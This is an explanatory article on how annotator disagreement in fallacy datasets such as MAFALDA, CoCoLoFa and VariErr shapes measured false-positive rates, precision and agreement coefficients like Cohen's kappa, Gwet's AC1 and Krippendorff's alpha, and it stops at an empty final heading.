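# Annotator disagreement in fallacy datasets and its effect on measured false-positive rates

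## What fallacy datasets contain and how a false positive is counted

A fallacy dataset is a collection of texts in which people have marked faulty arguments and named the fault in each. Researchers use these datasets to train and test fallacy checkers, which are programs or language models that report whether a text contains a fallacy and usually name it. The tests rely on human judgements, and careful readers often judge the same passage differently.

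*MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023) uses the sentence "Use disinfectants or you will get Covid-19!" to show how background knowledge changes a verdict. One reader takes it as a plausible warning, while another, who believes that the virus does not spread via contaminated surfaces, sees an appeal to fear. If a checker flags the sentence, the flag is a false positive according to the first reader but not the second. Most datasets hold only one answer for each sentence, so the checker's score depends on which reader supplied it.

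Helwe and colleagues define an argument as a conclusion and one or more premises meant to establish it, and any of these parts may be unstated. They define a fallacy as an argument whose premises do not entail the conclusion. *Argotario* (Habernal, Hannemann and colleagues, 2017) starts from an older definition by the philosopher Charles Hamblin, that a fallacy is an argument that seems valid but is not. Hamblin's definition adds the condition that the argument must seem valid, and whether it does varies with the reader.

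Under a strict reading of the entailment version, most everyday reasoning would be fallacious, since a medical study or a weather forecast supports a conclusion without guaranteeing it. Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Missci*, therefore accept strong inductive support, reasoning that empirical evidence rarely allows a deduction. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, also use "valid" much more loosely than deductive validity, for whatever a benchmark places in its non-fallacious class.

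A checker performs detection, which means deciding whether a passage is fallacious at all, and classification, which means naming the type of fallacy. In an example from *Logical Fallacy Detection* (Jin, Lalwani and colleagues, 2022), a speaker calls the drivers in Richmond terrible and then asks why everyone in a big city drives like that. The dataset labels this ad hominem, an attack on people in place of an argument. The model predicted "faulty generalization", which the paper lists among the model's incorrect but reasonable predictions. Both labels name a fallacy, so the prediction counts as an error in classification but not in detection. The dispute over the disinfectant sentence is about detection, and such disputes are common. For *CoCoLoFa*, Yeh, Wan and Huang (2024) asked two linguists to relabel 237 news comments, and most of the linguists' disagreements were about whether a comment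 was fallacious rather than which type of fallacy it contained.

Each label applies to a stretch of text called a span. Helwe and colleagues define a span as the shortest run of whole sentences that contains the premises and the conclusion. Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli (2025), in *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation*, let spans start and end at any word. Their spans average 7.6 tokens (words or punctuation marks), with averages by fallacy type ranging from 2.5 for loaded language to 36 for a strawman. The gold label is the dataset label that counts as correct when someone scores a checker. The negative class consists of all passages with the gold label "no fallacy", "none" or "valid".

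### The four outcomes and the rates

For detection, each passage falls into one of four cells.

| | Gold label: fallacy | Gold label: no fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| Checker flags the passage | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Checker does not flag it | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

Three rates follow from the counts:

- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP)
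- Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

The false-positive rate is the share of passages without a fallacy label that the checker flags. Precision is the share of flagged passages that have a fallacy label. People easily confuse the two, and they can differ widely when fallacies are rare.

Imagine 1,000 passages of ordinary prose, 20 of them fallacious. A checker with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% catches 16 of the 20 fallacies and also flags 49 of the 980 other passages. It raises 65 flags, of which 16 are right, so its precision is just under 25%. A reader who hears only "5% false positives" would not expect three flags in four to be wrong. The general relation, with π for the share of fallacious passages, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate, is:

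Precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The same checker would have a very different precision on a typical test set. The test portion of CoCoLoFa, the dataset of Yeh and colleagues, has 481 fallacious comments and 317 others. With the same recall and false-positive rate, the checker would raise about 385 correct flags and 16 wrong ones there, a precision of 96%. The difference comes entirely from the share of comments that are fallacious. Dataset designers partly choose that share. Yeh and colleagues, for example, assigned more fallacy-free comments in their last round of collection to get more negative examples. The share is probably lower outside datasets. Habernal and colleagues cite work by Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci, who argue that fully fledged fallacies are harder to find in real life than people commonly assume.

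False-positive rates can be higher than 5%. A small language model that Singh and colleagues trained on CoCoLoFa flagged 16.6% of that dataset's own negative class. At that rate, with recall still at 80%, precision in the 1,000-passage example drops to about 9%.

Many papers on fallacy checkers report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, but no false-positive rate. F1 ignores true negatives, so readers can't calculate the false-positive rate from it alone. Yeh and colleagues report a best detection F1 of 0.86. If that is the F1 for the fallacious class of their test set, it could come from 95% precision and 79% recall, which implies a false-positive rate of about 6%, or from 79% precision and 94% recall, which implies a rate of about 38%.

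Precision can also mislead when a dataset contains only fallacies. Jin and colleagues report a precision of 55.25% for their best model on LOGIC, which is such a dataset. A false positive in that calculation is a passage to which the model gave the wrong fallacy type, so the figure measures how well the model classifies fallacies, not whether it can tell them from sound arguments.

Span labels make the count even harder because there is no natural number of true negatives. A text of five sentences contains 15 possible runs of consecutive sentences, and annotators may mark one of them. If the other 14 counted as true negatives, almost any checker would have a tiny false-positive rate. Helwe and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring spans with precision and recall only, and their gold standard has no entry for a span that is simply not fallacious. Calculating a false-positive rate therefore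 requires counting whole passages instead. Singh and colleagues extracted 63 "none" items from MAFALDA, so one contested item changes the rate by 1.6 percentage points.

### The main datasets

The datasets differ first in the source of their fallacies. Jin and colleagues collected the textbook cases in LOGIC from student quiz sites and other teaching material. Two other datasets contain arguments that people wrote on request. In the online game Argotario, players write an argument of a given fallacy type and try to make it look sound, while other players guess the type or answer that there is no fallacy. For CoCoLoFa, 143 crowd workers wrote comments under 648 news articles, with suggestions from an assistant built on GPT-4. The workers were told which fallacy type to use, if any, in each comment.

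The remaining collections draw on arguments that people made for their own purposes. In *Breaking Down the Invisible Wall of Informal Fallacies in Online Discussions*, Sahai, Balalau and Horincar (2021) started from Reddit comments that mention a fallacy, treated the mentions as noisy labels and cleaned the data. Goffredo and colleagues built two corpora of US presidential debates, one covering 1960 to 2016 and the other 1960 to 2020. Glockner and colleagues built Missci from fact-checks of health claims that misuse a scientific publication. Their annotators reconstructed the faulty step from the study to the claim, so the fallacy often does not appear in the original wording. MAFALDA contains texts from earlier datasets with new labels. FAINA, by Ramponi and colleagues, contains Italian Twitter posts about migration, climate change and public health.

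The last dataset in the list is the climate dataset from *Multitask Instruction-based Prompting for Fallacy Recognition* (Alhindi, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2023). Sizes in the table come from the paper that introduced each dataset, except that the size of the Reddit corpus comes from Yeh and colleagues and the sizes of the debate corpora come from Ramponi and colleagues.

| Dataset | Source of texts | Size | Types | Unit labelled | Negative class |
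|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOGIC | Quiz and teaching websites | 2,449 examples | 13 | Short example | None |
| LogicClimate | Climate news articles on the Climate Feedback site | 1,079 samples | 13, as in LOGIC | Sentence with the marked span | None |
| Climate | 92 articles from the same site | 778 segments, 477 fallacious | 10 | Segment, mostly 1–3 sentences | 301 segments |
| Argotario | Players of an online game | About 1,160 fallacious arguments | 5 | Answer to a question or post | Yes; 429 items as Yeh and colleagues count them |
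| Reddit corpus | Reddit comments | 3,358 items | 8 | Span in a comment | 1,650 items |
| ElecDeb60to16 | US presidential debates | 1,628 instances | 14 | Excerpt | None |
| ElecDeb60to20 | US presidential debates | 1,989 instances | 6 | Span | Unmarked text only |
| CoCoLoFa | Crowd workers' comments on news | 7,706 comments | 8 | Whole comment | 3,130 comments |
| Missci | Fact-checks of health claims | 184 arguments, 435 faulty steps | 9 | Step from study to claim | None |
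| MAFALDA | Earlier fallacy datasets | 200 texts, 260 fallacies | More than 20 | Run of whole sentences | 63 items as Singh and colleagues extract them |
| FAINA | Italian Twitter posts | 1,440 posts, 11,064 spans from two annotators | 20 | Run of words | Unmarked text only |

Reported sizes for the same dataset sometimes differ. Alhindi and colleagues count about 4,500 examples in LOGIC, whereas Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino (2026), in *Beyond Logical Forms*, give the original figure of 2,449. Yeh and colleagues count 909 fallacious items among Argotario's 1,338, fewer than the roughly 1,160 that the game's developers had gathered by 2017. Jin and colleagues themselves give LogicClimate's size as 1,109 in their introduction and 1,079 where they describe the data.

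The number of fallacy types is also uncertain. Papadopulos and colleagues found slippery slopes in LOGIC's hasty generalization class, and its "intentional fallacy" class also includes shifting the burden of proof, moving the goalposts and "no true Scotsman". Ramponi and colleagues count 14 types in the older debate corpus, while Helwe and colleagues count six. Sub-categories probably explain the difference.

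The last column matters most for a false-positive rate. On LOGIC and LogicClimate, FP and TN are both zero because no passage has the gold label "no fallacy". The false-positive rate is then zero divided by zero, so it is undefined for these datasets alone. A checker that flagged every passage would have perfect precision and recall for detection on either dataset. Missci also lacks non-fallacious examples by design, since every argument in it is misinformation.

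Researchers testing fallacy detection on LOGIC have to take sound sentences from elsewhere. *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* (2024) describes one such test, which combines fallacies from LOGIC or LogicClimate with "valid" sentences from SNLI, a general dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The resulting false-positive rate depends on this combination of datasets. The two sources differ in topic and style, so a checker could learn to tell them apart without judging any reasoning.

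### LogicClimate and Climate

Two of the datasets, LogicClimate and Climate, have similar names and both use articles from Climate Feedback, a website where scientists review news coverage of climate change.

For LogicClimate, two native English speakers read the articles sentence by sentence and marked every fallacy they found, using the 13 types from LOGIC. Each sample is the sentence around a marked span, and one sample can have several types. Jin and colleagues intended LogicClimate as a harder test for models trained on quiz examples, and their best model's F1 fell from 58.77% on LOGIC to 27.23% on LogicClimate.

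Alhindi and colleagues began instead with segments on which the site's reviewers had commented. Their annotators read each segment with the scientist's comment and chose from ten fallacy types that Musi and colleagues had developed for misinformation about Covid-19. These include cherry picking and evading the burden of proof, neither of which is a separate class in LOGIC. A label in one dataset may therefore have no counterpart in the other, and a checker's scores on the two are not comparable. Alhindi and colleagues left LogicClimate out of their experiments because they found its segments too long, in some cases several paragraphs. This is hard to reconcile with the average of 36 tokens that Jin and colleagues report.

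The two datasets also differ in what testers can measure with them. Climate's annotators judged 301 of its 778 segments not to be fallacious, so in principle testers can use it to measure a false-positive rate. But Alhindi and colleagues trained and tested their models only on the 477 fallacious segments, and their published scores for Climate are classification scores.

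## Why careful annotators label the same passage differently

Two careful annotators can agree that a passage contains a fallacy but disagree about which one. They can also disagree about whether it contains a fallacy at all, and this kind of disagreement can change a false-positive rate.

### What readers disagree about

Some passages fit two fallacy types equally well. In an example from Helwe and colleagues, a speaker concludes that his favourite candidate will win the next New Hampshire primary because he won the last one. An annotator who thinks the two elections are unrelated will call this false causality. Another may think that a past winner has an advantage because more voters know him, and that the speaker's mistake is to ignore everything else that decides an election, which is causal oversimplification. Their labels differ because they disagree about how elections work, although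 both think the argument is bad. The team that labelled MAFALDA discussed every fallacious span together and recorded alternatives where it did not settle on one label. It gave at least two labels to 65 of 203 spans, or 32% (the paper gives 28%).

Type definitions can also overlap. In MAFALDA's template for an appeal to ridicule, one person misrepresents another's claim to make it look absurd. In its strawman template, one person distorts another's claim and attacks the distortion. Almost any passage that fits the ridicule template therefore fits the strawman template as well. In one of the paper's examples, a speaker responds to a plan to halve carbon emissions by asking whether we will all stop breathing next. The paper labels this ridicule, but an annotator could defend either label. This overlap comes from how the types are defined, so a better list could remove some of it. It was also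 less common in the data than the templates suggest. Most types shared a span with any other particular type less than 30% of the time. An exception was guilt by association, which appeared alongside abusive ad hominem 38% of the time. Both are forms of ad hominem.

Annotators often disagree about whether a passage contains a fallacy because part of the argument is unstated and they have to decide how much to read in. Helwe and colleagues give the slogan "Are you for America? Vote for me?" One reader infers an unstated "or you must be against America" and marks a false dilemma. Another doesn't infer this and marks nothing, and no word in the text settles which of them is right.

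Readers also have different thresholds for fear and insult. MAFALDA defines an appeal to fear as an argument that uses fear or threats as its main justification, and "main" is a matter of degree. Two annotators can notice the same frightening sentence and agree on what it means, yet disagree about whether it is the main justification. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) object to treating emotion as a fallacy in itself, since a person in a burning house has good reason to be afraid. An annotator who shares that view will mark fewer appeals to fear than one who labels any alarming language as a fallacy. Helwe and colleagues found appeals to emotion especially hard for both people and models, and suspect this is because so much emotional writing contains no fallacy.

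Unlike a disagreement over a threshold, a disagreement caused by differences in background knowledge may have a factual answer. For example, the plausibility of the warning about disinfectants and Covid-19 depends on how the virus spreads, which an annotator can look up. MAFALDA's guidelines encouraged annotators to use search engines, Wikipedia and books on argumentation. But annotators who agree on the facts may still disagree about whether to judge the warning by what they know now or by what its writer could have known at the time.

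### Three definitions of a fallacy

Annotators who agree about every fact and every unstated premise can still label a passage differently, because they have different ideas of what a fallacy is. MAFALDA sets the highest standard by requiring the premises to entail the conclusion. Suppose a commuter reasons that the bus has come at 8:05 every weekday this year, so it will come at 8:05 tomorrow. The bus could still be late, so on a strict reading this is a fallacy, just like "I met two aggressive dogs, so all dogs must be aggressive", the paper's example of a hasty generalization.

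The definitions of the individual types cover fewer arguments. MAFALDA defines a hasty generalization as one based on insufficient or unrepresentative evidence, but a year of weekdays is sufficient and representative evidence for a prediction about tomorrow's bus. An annotator who applies the general definition would therefore call the commuter's argument fallacious but find no type to give it, while one who goes straight to the list of types would mark nothing.

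Labels under the strict reading can also vary with the unstated premises a reader supplies. If a reader adds the premise that a bus which has always been punctual will be punctual tomorrow, the conclusion follows, and the argument has a doubtful premise but is no longer a fallacy under the definition. A sufficiently generous reader could make any argument valid by adding premises.

The philosopher Douglas Walton started from argumentation schemes, which are common patterns of everyday reasoning, such as an appeal to expert opinion or a warning about consequences. An argument that follows a scheme gives its conclusion provisional support, which holds until someone raises a doubt that the arguer cannot answer. Each scheme comes with critical questions that list the likely doubts. For the argument from consequences, *Flee the Flaw* (Robbani, Reisert and colleagues, 2024) lists three things to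 check: how the action connects to the consequence, how good the evidence is, and whether anyone has dealt with consequences that point the other way. In its simplest form, this approach treats a fallacy as an argument that fails one of its critical questions. Walton himself distinguished a fallacy from a merely weak argument by requiring that it also look correct and seriously obstruct the purpose of the conversation.

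Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, two Dutch scholars of argumentation, treated an argument as part of a discussion in which two parties try to resolve a difference of opinion. They drew up ten rules for such discussions and counted any move that breaks a rule as a fallacy. For example, a party must not stop the other from raising doubts, and must defend a claim when asked to. A party also must not treat a claim as conclusively defended unless the defence uses a suitable argument scheme and applies it correctly.

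The three definitions differ widely on appeals to expert opinion. In the table, a speaker argues that a heart drug is safe for people over 70 because a cardiologist says so. The actor's endorsement is MAFALDA's example of an appeal to authority.

| Version of the argument | Premises do not entail the conclusion | A critical question fails | A discussion rule is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cardiologist calls the drug safe, and the speaker can answer questions about her and her evidence | Fallacy | No fallacy | No fallacy |
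| A famous actor says a health supplement works, so it must be effective | Fallacy | Fallacy, because the actor has no expertise in the field | Fallacy, because the speaker misapplies the scheme |
| A cardiologist calls the drug safe, and the speaker tells doubters that only cardiologists may question her | Fallacy | No fallacy in the argument itself if the questions have good answers | Fallacy, because the speaker shuts out doubt |

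The appeal to the actor is fallacious under all three definitions. Under the entailment definition, the honest appeal to a cardiologist is also fallacious, since cardiologists can be wrong. If annotators applied that definition strictly, the negative class would contain only deductively valid arguments and passages with no argument. A checker that flagged the honest appeal would score a true positive under the entailment definition but a false positive under either of the other two.

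Datasets usually show the annotator a sentence or short post with little context, which makes the choice of label harder. Walton's critical questions for expert opinion ask whether the person is a credible expert, whether the claim lies in her field, what exactly she said, whether she is trustworthy, whether other experts agree, and whether evidence supports her claim. An annotator who reads only "A cardiologist says the drug is safe" can answer the question about her field but little else. Some annotators will count the unanswered questions against the argument, and others will give the speaker the benefit of the doubt. Applying van Eemeren and Grootendorst's rules requires even more context, because an annotator can't tell from one sentence whether its writer would have listened to an objection.

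MAFALDA's entry for appeal to authority does not settle the case of the cardiologist. Its informal definition covers authorities who may lack relevant expertise, which excludes her, but its formal template describes someone "seen as an authority on the facts relevant to P" who claims P, which includes her. The entry also sensibly exempts scientific consensus where it applies, but a consensus does not entail its conclusion either, so the exemption departs from the paper's general definition.

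The definition also determines whether annotators label passages that contain no argument. Helwe and colleagues leave slogans, flag-waving and repetition out of MAFALDA because these techniques do not involve premises and a conclusion, but Ramponi and colleagues include loaded language in FAINA. An annotator accustomed to FAINA's list would mark an inflammatory phrase that MAFALDA's annotators would leave unlabeled.

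### Telling mistakes from human label variation

Annotators also make mistakes. They misread a sentence, misunderstand the instructions or click the wrong box. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) separates these mistakes from human label variation, meaning plausible variation in annotation, which can come from an ambiguous text, an uncertain annotator, a genuine disagreement, or a question with several correct answers. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement", which implies that the views cannot all be right. In the primary example, the speaker may both exaggerate the effect of the last win and ignore the other causes.

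The distinction is hard to apply because two conflicting labels look the same whether they reflect an error or useful variation. Plank lists separating the two as an open problem. In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to solve it by asking annotators for their reasons and letting them change their minds.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues studied natural language inference, in which an annotator reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis is true given the premise (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). This task is closely related to fallacy detection because MAFALDA's definition of a fallacy also depends on whether one statement entails another. The researchers took 500 items from a collection in which earlier annotators had disagreed. The four annotators were Master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first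 author.

In the first round, each of four annotators gave every item one or more labels, with a one-sentence explanation for each, or answered "I don't know". This produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs. At least a month later, the same annotators saw all the pairs for each item, including their own, without names attached, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label on an item as an error if none of the annotators who gave it still accepted their own explanation.

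In one item, the premise reports that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the hypothesis claims that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the premise gives only the lower end of the price range. A third chose entailment, but everyone, including that annotator, rejected the explanation for it in the second round. The fourth chose contradiction, reasoning that the text mentions cents, not $5, but later withdrew that explanation. The paper's rule therefore counts contradiction as an error here, even though two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation.

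The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

| Explanations counted | Number | Different labels per item, on average | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from the first round | 1,933 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Those their own author still accepted | 1,712 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Those at least two of the three other annotators accepted | 1,601 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

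Annotators did not endorse about 11% of their own explanations when they reviewed them, and 188 of the 500 items had at least one label that counted as an error. Mistakes were therefore common even among careful people with relevant training, but removing the mistakes did not produce full agreement. After the annotators' review of their own work, items still had an average of one and a half labels, and alpha had risen only from 0.35 to 0.50. Dropping labels that most colleagues rejected raised alpha to 0.69, but this rise is harder to interpret because such a filter tends to raise agreement even if some of the rejected labels were defensible. The starting value is also lower than one would expect on ordinary items, since the researchers deliberately chose disputed ones.

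### Separating the item from the annotator

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (April 2026), Chew, Eckman and colleagues proposed a statistical method for separating the sources of annotator disagreement. They borrow from survey research and psychological testing, which treat a recorded answer as a true value plus several kinds of error. The errors arise because some items are hard for everyone, some annotators are consistently stricter or more careless than others, and any annotator's judgment can vary from day to day. They also add a term for human label variation, which lets each annotator have their own "true" label for each item.

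They tried the method on the VariErr data, so their results are a second look at the same four annotators rather than independent evidence. Their main model predicts whether a judge accepts another person's label:

log-odds of acceptance = constant + item + labeller + judge + labeller–judge pair

The item term is high for items on which judges accept most labels. The labeller term measures how often judges tend to accept a given labeller's labels, and the judge term measures how readily a given judge accepts labels. The pair term measures how much more or less often a particular judge accepts a particular labeller's work than the other terms predict. The model estimates how much each term varies.

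| Source of variation | Variance | Share of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 | 49% |
| Item | 0.94 | 40% |
| Labeller–judge pair | 0.23 | 10% |
| Labeller | 0.02 | 1% |

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this task better than one shared truth, but their numbers only partly support this. They describe a task with individual truths as one where the labeller and pair variances are much larger than the item variance. Here the item variance is about four times the pair variance, and the labeller variance is close to zero. The judge variance is the largest, which means that the four people differed mainly in how strict they were. This fits the different thresholds for fear and insult better than it fits rival interpretations.

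The model also has no term for how a particular annotator reads a particular item, so differences like the dispute over disinfectants are counted as leftover variation, together with ordinary slips. In a logistic model, the leftover variance is fixed at π²/3, or about 3.29, which is more than the sum of the four estimated variances on the same scale.

Chew and colleagues modelled how often four annotators rejected their own earlier labels, and found a variance of 1.41 between annotators and almost none between items. Some annotators were much more willing than others to change their minds. Under VariErr's definition of an error, a self-critical annotator will therefore appear to make many mistakes, while a stubborn one will appear to contribute legitimate variation.

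Chew and colleagues acknowledge other explanations for the pattern among pairs. Two annotators may accept each other's labels because they learned from the same guidelines or use the same shortcut, and experts and novices may form separate groups. They therefore describe their diagnostic as evidence for human label variation, not proof of it. With only four people, the estimates for judges and labellers are also uncertain.

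### Filling in a template of the argument

Written explanations show why an annotator chose a label, but they are hard to compare. Robbani and colleagues instead have annotators record the structure of each argument in a fixed form. They took 400 arguments from LOGIC, 100 for each of four fallacy types. For each type, they wrote four templates with blanks to fill in and added a fifth option for arguments that fit none of the templates.

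In one example, a writer advises against taking further advanced courses at Stanford because a class in natural language processing hurt the writer's grades. The template for this faulty generalization has three lines:

- Conclusion: [A] is bad.
- Premise: [A] suppresses [C], which is good.
- Supporting premise: [A′], which is only a part of [A], suppresses [C].

The annotator enters "further advanced courses" for A, "NLP class" for A′ and "GPA" for C. The completed form shows that the reasoning goes wrong in the step from one class to all advanced courses. Annotators who disagree can compare their entries line by line.

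A postdoctoral researcher in argument mining and a graduate student in argumentation did the annotation. They developed the guidelines over several rounds on 200 arguments, comparing their answers after each round. The table gives their agreement on which of the five options to choose, measured with Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1, which both correct for chance agreement. The last column shows how often each annotator found a template that fitted.

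| Fallacy type | AC1 | Alpha | Template found (annotator 1 / annotator 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False causality | 0.71 | 0.65 | 95% / 96% |
| False dilemma | 0.63 | 0.44 | 90% / 91% |
| Fallacy of credibility | 0.58 | 0.49 | 64% / 83% |
| Faulty generalization | 0.40 | 0.36 | 68% / 76% |

Robbani and colleagues report an overall alpha of 0.54 and call it high, although the plain average of the four values is 0.49. The figure is modest given how much help the annotators had. They knew in advance that each argument was fallacious and which type LOGIC had assigned to it, so they didn't have to decide the questions that cause most of the disagreement elsewhere.

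After the annotators had settled the fallacy type, many of their remaining disagreements were about whether any template fitted. For faulty generalization, 60% arose because one annotator filled in a template and the other chose "none fits", typically because the argument was complicated or left too much unsaid. The annotators also had different thresholds for what counted as a fit. For fallacies of credibility, one found a suitable template for 83 arguments and the other for only 64.

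The specialists also found that several templates could fit the same argument, so they adopted rules for choosing between them. In "We either have to cut taxes or leave a huge debt for our children", the blank for A could hold "taxes" or "cut taxes". They generally preferred things to events, which favours "taxes". But they also had a rule about preserving the speaker's explicit intention, which favours "cut taxes", and the guidelines give that rule priority. This priority makes the annotations consistent, but an annotator who wrote "taxes" would not have misunderstood the argument.

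### Emotional wording and missed fallacies

Wording can affect what annotators notice even when the reasoning stays the same. Chen and colleagues tested this by having language models add emotion to fallacious arguments. They chose 200 arguments from LOGIC, 40 for each of five fallacy types: faulty generalization, false causality, circular claim, ad populum and ad hominem. They generated four emotional versions of each, for a total of 1,000 arguments including the originals.

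The models added a short personal story or a vivid image, or replaced neutral words with loaded ones. For example, replacing words changed "People who don't like K-pop are racist" to "People who hate K-pop are racist". In an earlier check on a small sample, the four models chosen for the main study nearly always preserved the original reasoning when they made these changes.

Chen and colleagues then divided the arguments at random into 20 batches of 50, and three crowd workers labelled each batch. The workers were native English speakers in the United States or Britain who had completed some higher education. For each argument they picked one of the five fallacy types or "none", named the emotion they felt most strongly, and rated how convincing the argument was.

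The workers labelled about 91% of the original arguments as fallacious, but about 86% of the emotional versions. They were also worse at naming the type of fallacy in the emotional versions, where their F1, averaged over the types, was about 14.5% lower than the 0.563 they scored on the originals. Loaded words from one of the models had the largest effect, reducing F1 to 0.380. Workers who reported fear scored 0.283, compared with 0.437 for those who felt no particular emotion and 0.528 for those who felt enjoyment. This is a correlation, so it does not show that fear caused the errors.

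The answer options may explain part of the drop in detection. The five types did not include appeal to emotion, and the instructions were to choose "none" for a fallacy that was not on the list. A worker who thought the main fault in the new wording was its appeal to fear had no better option than "none". The study also contained no sound arguments, so nobody can calculate a false-positive rate from it.

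If emotional language makes annotators miss faulty reasoning, some passages that contain a fallacy will get the gold label "no fallacy". When a checker correctly flags one of these passages, the flag will be counted as a false positive.

### Lack of training as an explanation

A sceptic could reply that much of this disagreement arises because most annotators have never properly learned to recognise fallacies. A quiz that Chen and colleagues' crowd workers took before starting provides some support for this. On average, they got 3.81 of five textbook examples right, so they missed about one in four of the easiest cases.

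Agreement also varied widely between batches. Cohen's kappa, which likewise corrects for chance, averaged 0.303, but it was 0.014 in one batch and 0.591 in another. Because the researchers had assigned the arguments at random, differences between the arguments are unlikely to explain the gap. Some groups of workers were evidently more skilled or more attentive than others, and better selection or training would probably have helped. Clearer instructions might also have prevented some of the mistaken explanations that VariErr's annotators later withdrew.

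Lack of training does not explain all of the disagreement. The two linguists who relabelled comments for CoCoLoFa still disagreed, mostly about whether a comment was fallacious at all. MAFALDA's annotators wrote their own definitions and sometimes debated a single text for half an hour, yet they kept alternative labels on about a third of their spans. Robbani and colleagues' specialists reached an alpha of only 0.54 even though they were given the fallacy type. VariErr's annotators still defended different labels after a second look. More instruction seems unlikely to settle questions such as whether last year's win helps a candidate this year, or how much an argument can appeal to fear before it becomes fallacious.

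Higher agreement after training would not prove that the labels had improved. A trainer could teach every annotator that any appeal to an expert is a fallacy. They would then all label the cardiologist example a fallacy, and according to Walton's approach they would all be wrong. The rules for choosing between "taxes" and "cut taxes" also make people agree by giving them a convention to follow, though in that case the convention is harmless.

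A direct test would have the same people label fallacies before and after training and, each time, review their own explanations as VariErr's annotators did. Comparing the two reviews would show whether training reduced the number of labels annotators withdraw or only the number of different labels they defend. None of these studies ran such a test, so the share of disagreement that training could remove is still unknown.

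## How agreement is measured and what the published figures show

Most papers on fallacy datasets report annotator agreement as a single number. The simplest is the share of texts that two annotators labelled the same way, but this is hard to interpret because two people labelling texts by coin toss would agree on about half of them. Researchers therefore prefer coefficients that correct for the agreement expected by chance. These coefficients define chance in different ways, which matters a great deal when fallacies are rare.

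### Cohen's kappa

Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 for two annotators who each give every text one label. The formula is:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of texts on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if they assigned labels at random, with each annotator using each label as often as they actually did. Like Krippendorff's alpha, kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

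Suppose annotators A and B read 100 texts and decide only whether each contains a fallacy.

| | B: fallacy | B: no fallacy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fallacy | 35 | 13 | 48 |
| A: no fallacy | 12 | 40 | 52 |
| Total | 47 | 53 | 100 |

A and B agree on 35 + 40 = 75 of the 100 texts, so p_o is 0.75. A answers "fallacy" 48% of the time and B 47% of the time, so by chance both would do so on 0.48 × 0.47 = 22.6% of the texts. Both would answer "no fallacy" on 0.52 × 0.53 = 27.6%. The sum, p_e, is about 0.501, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.501) / (1 − 0.501), or about 0.50. This puts their agreement about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" under a widely used convention.

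### When fallacies are rare

Now suppose A and B read 100 texts of ordinary prose. Both find a fallacy in 5 texts and no fallacy in 85. Of the remaining 10, A alone flags 5 and B alone flags 5. Raw agreement rises from 75% to 90%, but kappa falls. Each annotator answers "no fallacy" 90% of the time, so p_e is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. For two labels, with π as the average share of texts that the annotators flag, it is:

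p_e = 2π(1 − π)

This estimate is highest when the annotators use both labels equally often and falls towards zero when they nearly always use only one. It is based on the idea that people who almost always answer "no fallacy" are mostly not guessing. In the example, π is 0.10, so p_e is 0.18 and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18), or about 0.88. For the earlier 100 texts, AC1 and kappa are both about 0.50 because the two labels were about equally common.

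A paper could thus describe agreement on the same 100 texts as moderate or excellent. Kappa better reflects how well A and B recognise fallacies, because they agreed on only 5 of the 15 texts that at least one of them flagged. AC1 better reflects how well they recognise texts without a fallacy, because they agreed on 85 of the 95 texts that at least one of them cleared.

### More annotators, sets of labels and spans

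Krippendorff's alpha measures disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected if all the labels were pooled and reassigned at random. In the balanced example, D_o is 0.25 and D_e is about 0.501, so alpha is 0.50, the same as kappa. Alpha is more flexible, however, because it works with any number of annotators, even when some of them skipped a text, and can count some disagreements as smaller than others.

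When annotators may give a text several labels, their answers can partly agree. If A chooses ad hominem, and B chooses both ad hominem and strawman, an all-or-nothing comparison treats this as complete disagreement. MASI distance, short for "measuring agreement on set-valued items", gives partial credit. It starts from a similarity score, which multiplies the share of all chosen labels that both annotators chose, here one in two, by a factor that depends on how the sets overlap. The factor is 1 for identical sets, two-thirds when one set contains the other, one-third when they overlap but each has a label the other lacks, and 0 when they share nothing. Here the similarity is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, so the distance is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. Researchers can use that distance in Krippendorff's alpha instead of counting each pair of answers as either "same" or "different".

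Agreement on spans is harder to measure because annotators choose where each span begins and ends. Comparing labels word by word would give a 36-word strawman as much weight as 14 short pieces of loaded language, and a word inside two overlapping fallacies would need two labels. Gamma avoids both problems by pairing the annotators' spans in the way that gives the smallest total mismatch. A pair adds more to the total the further apart its spans are, and an unpaired span adds a fixed penalty. Gamma then compares the total with what randomly placed spans would produce. A related coefficient, gamma-cat, takes the pairs as given and measures whether the annotators gave both spans in a pair the same type.

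Ramponi and colleagues chose these two measures over alpha for FAINA because its spans vary in length and often overlap.

### The published figures

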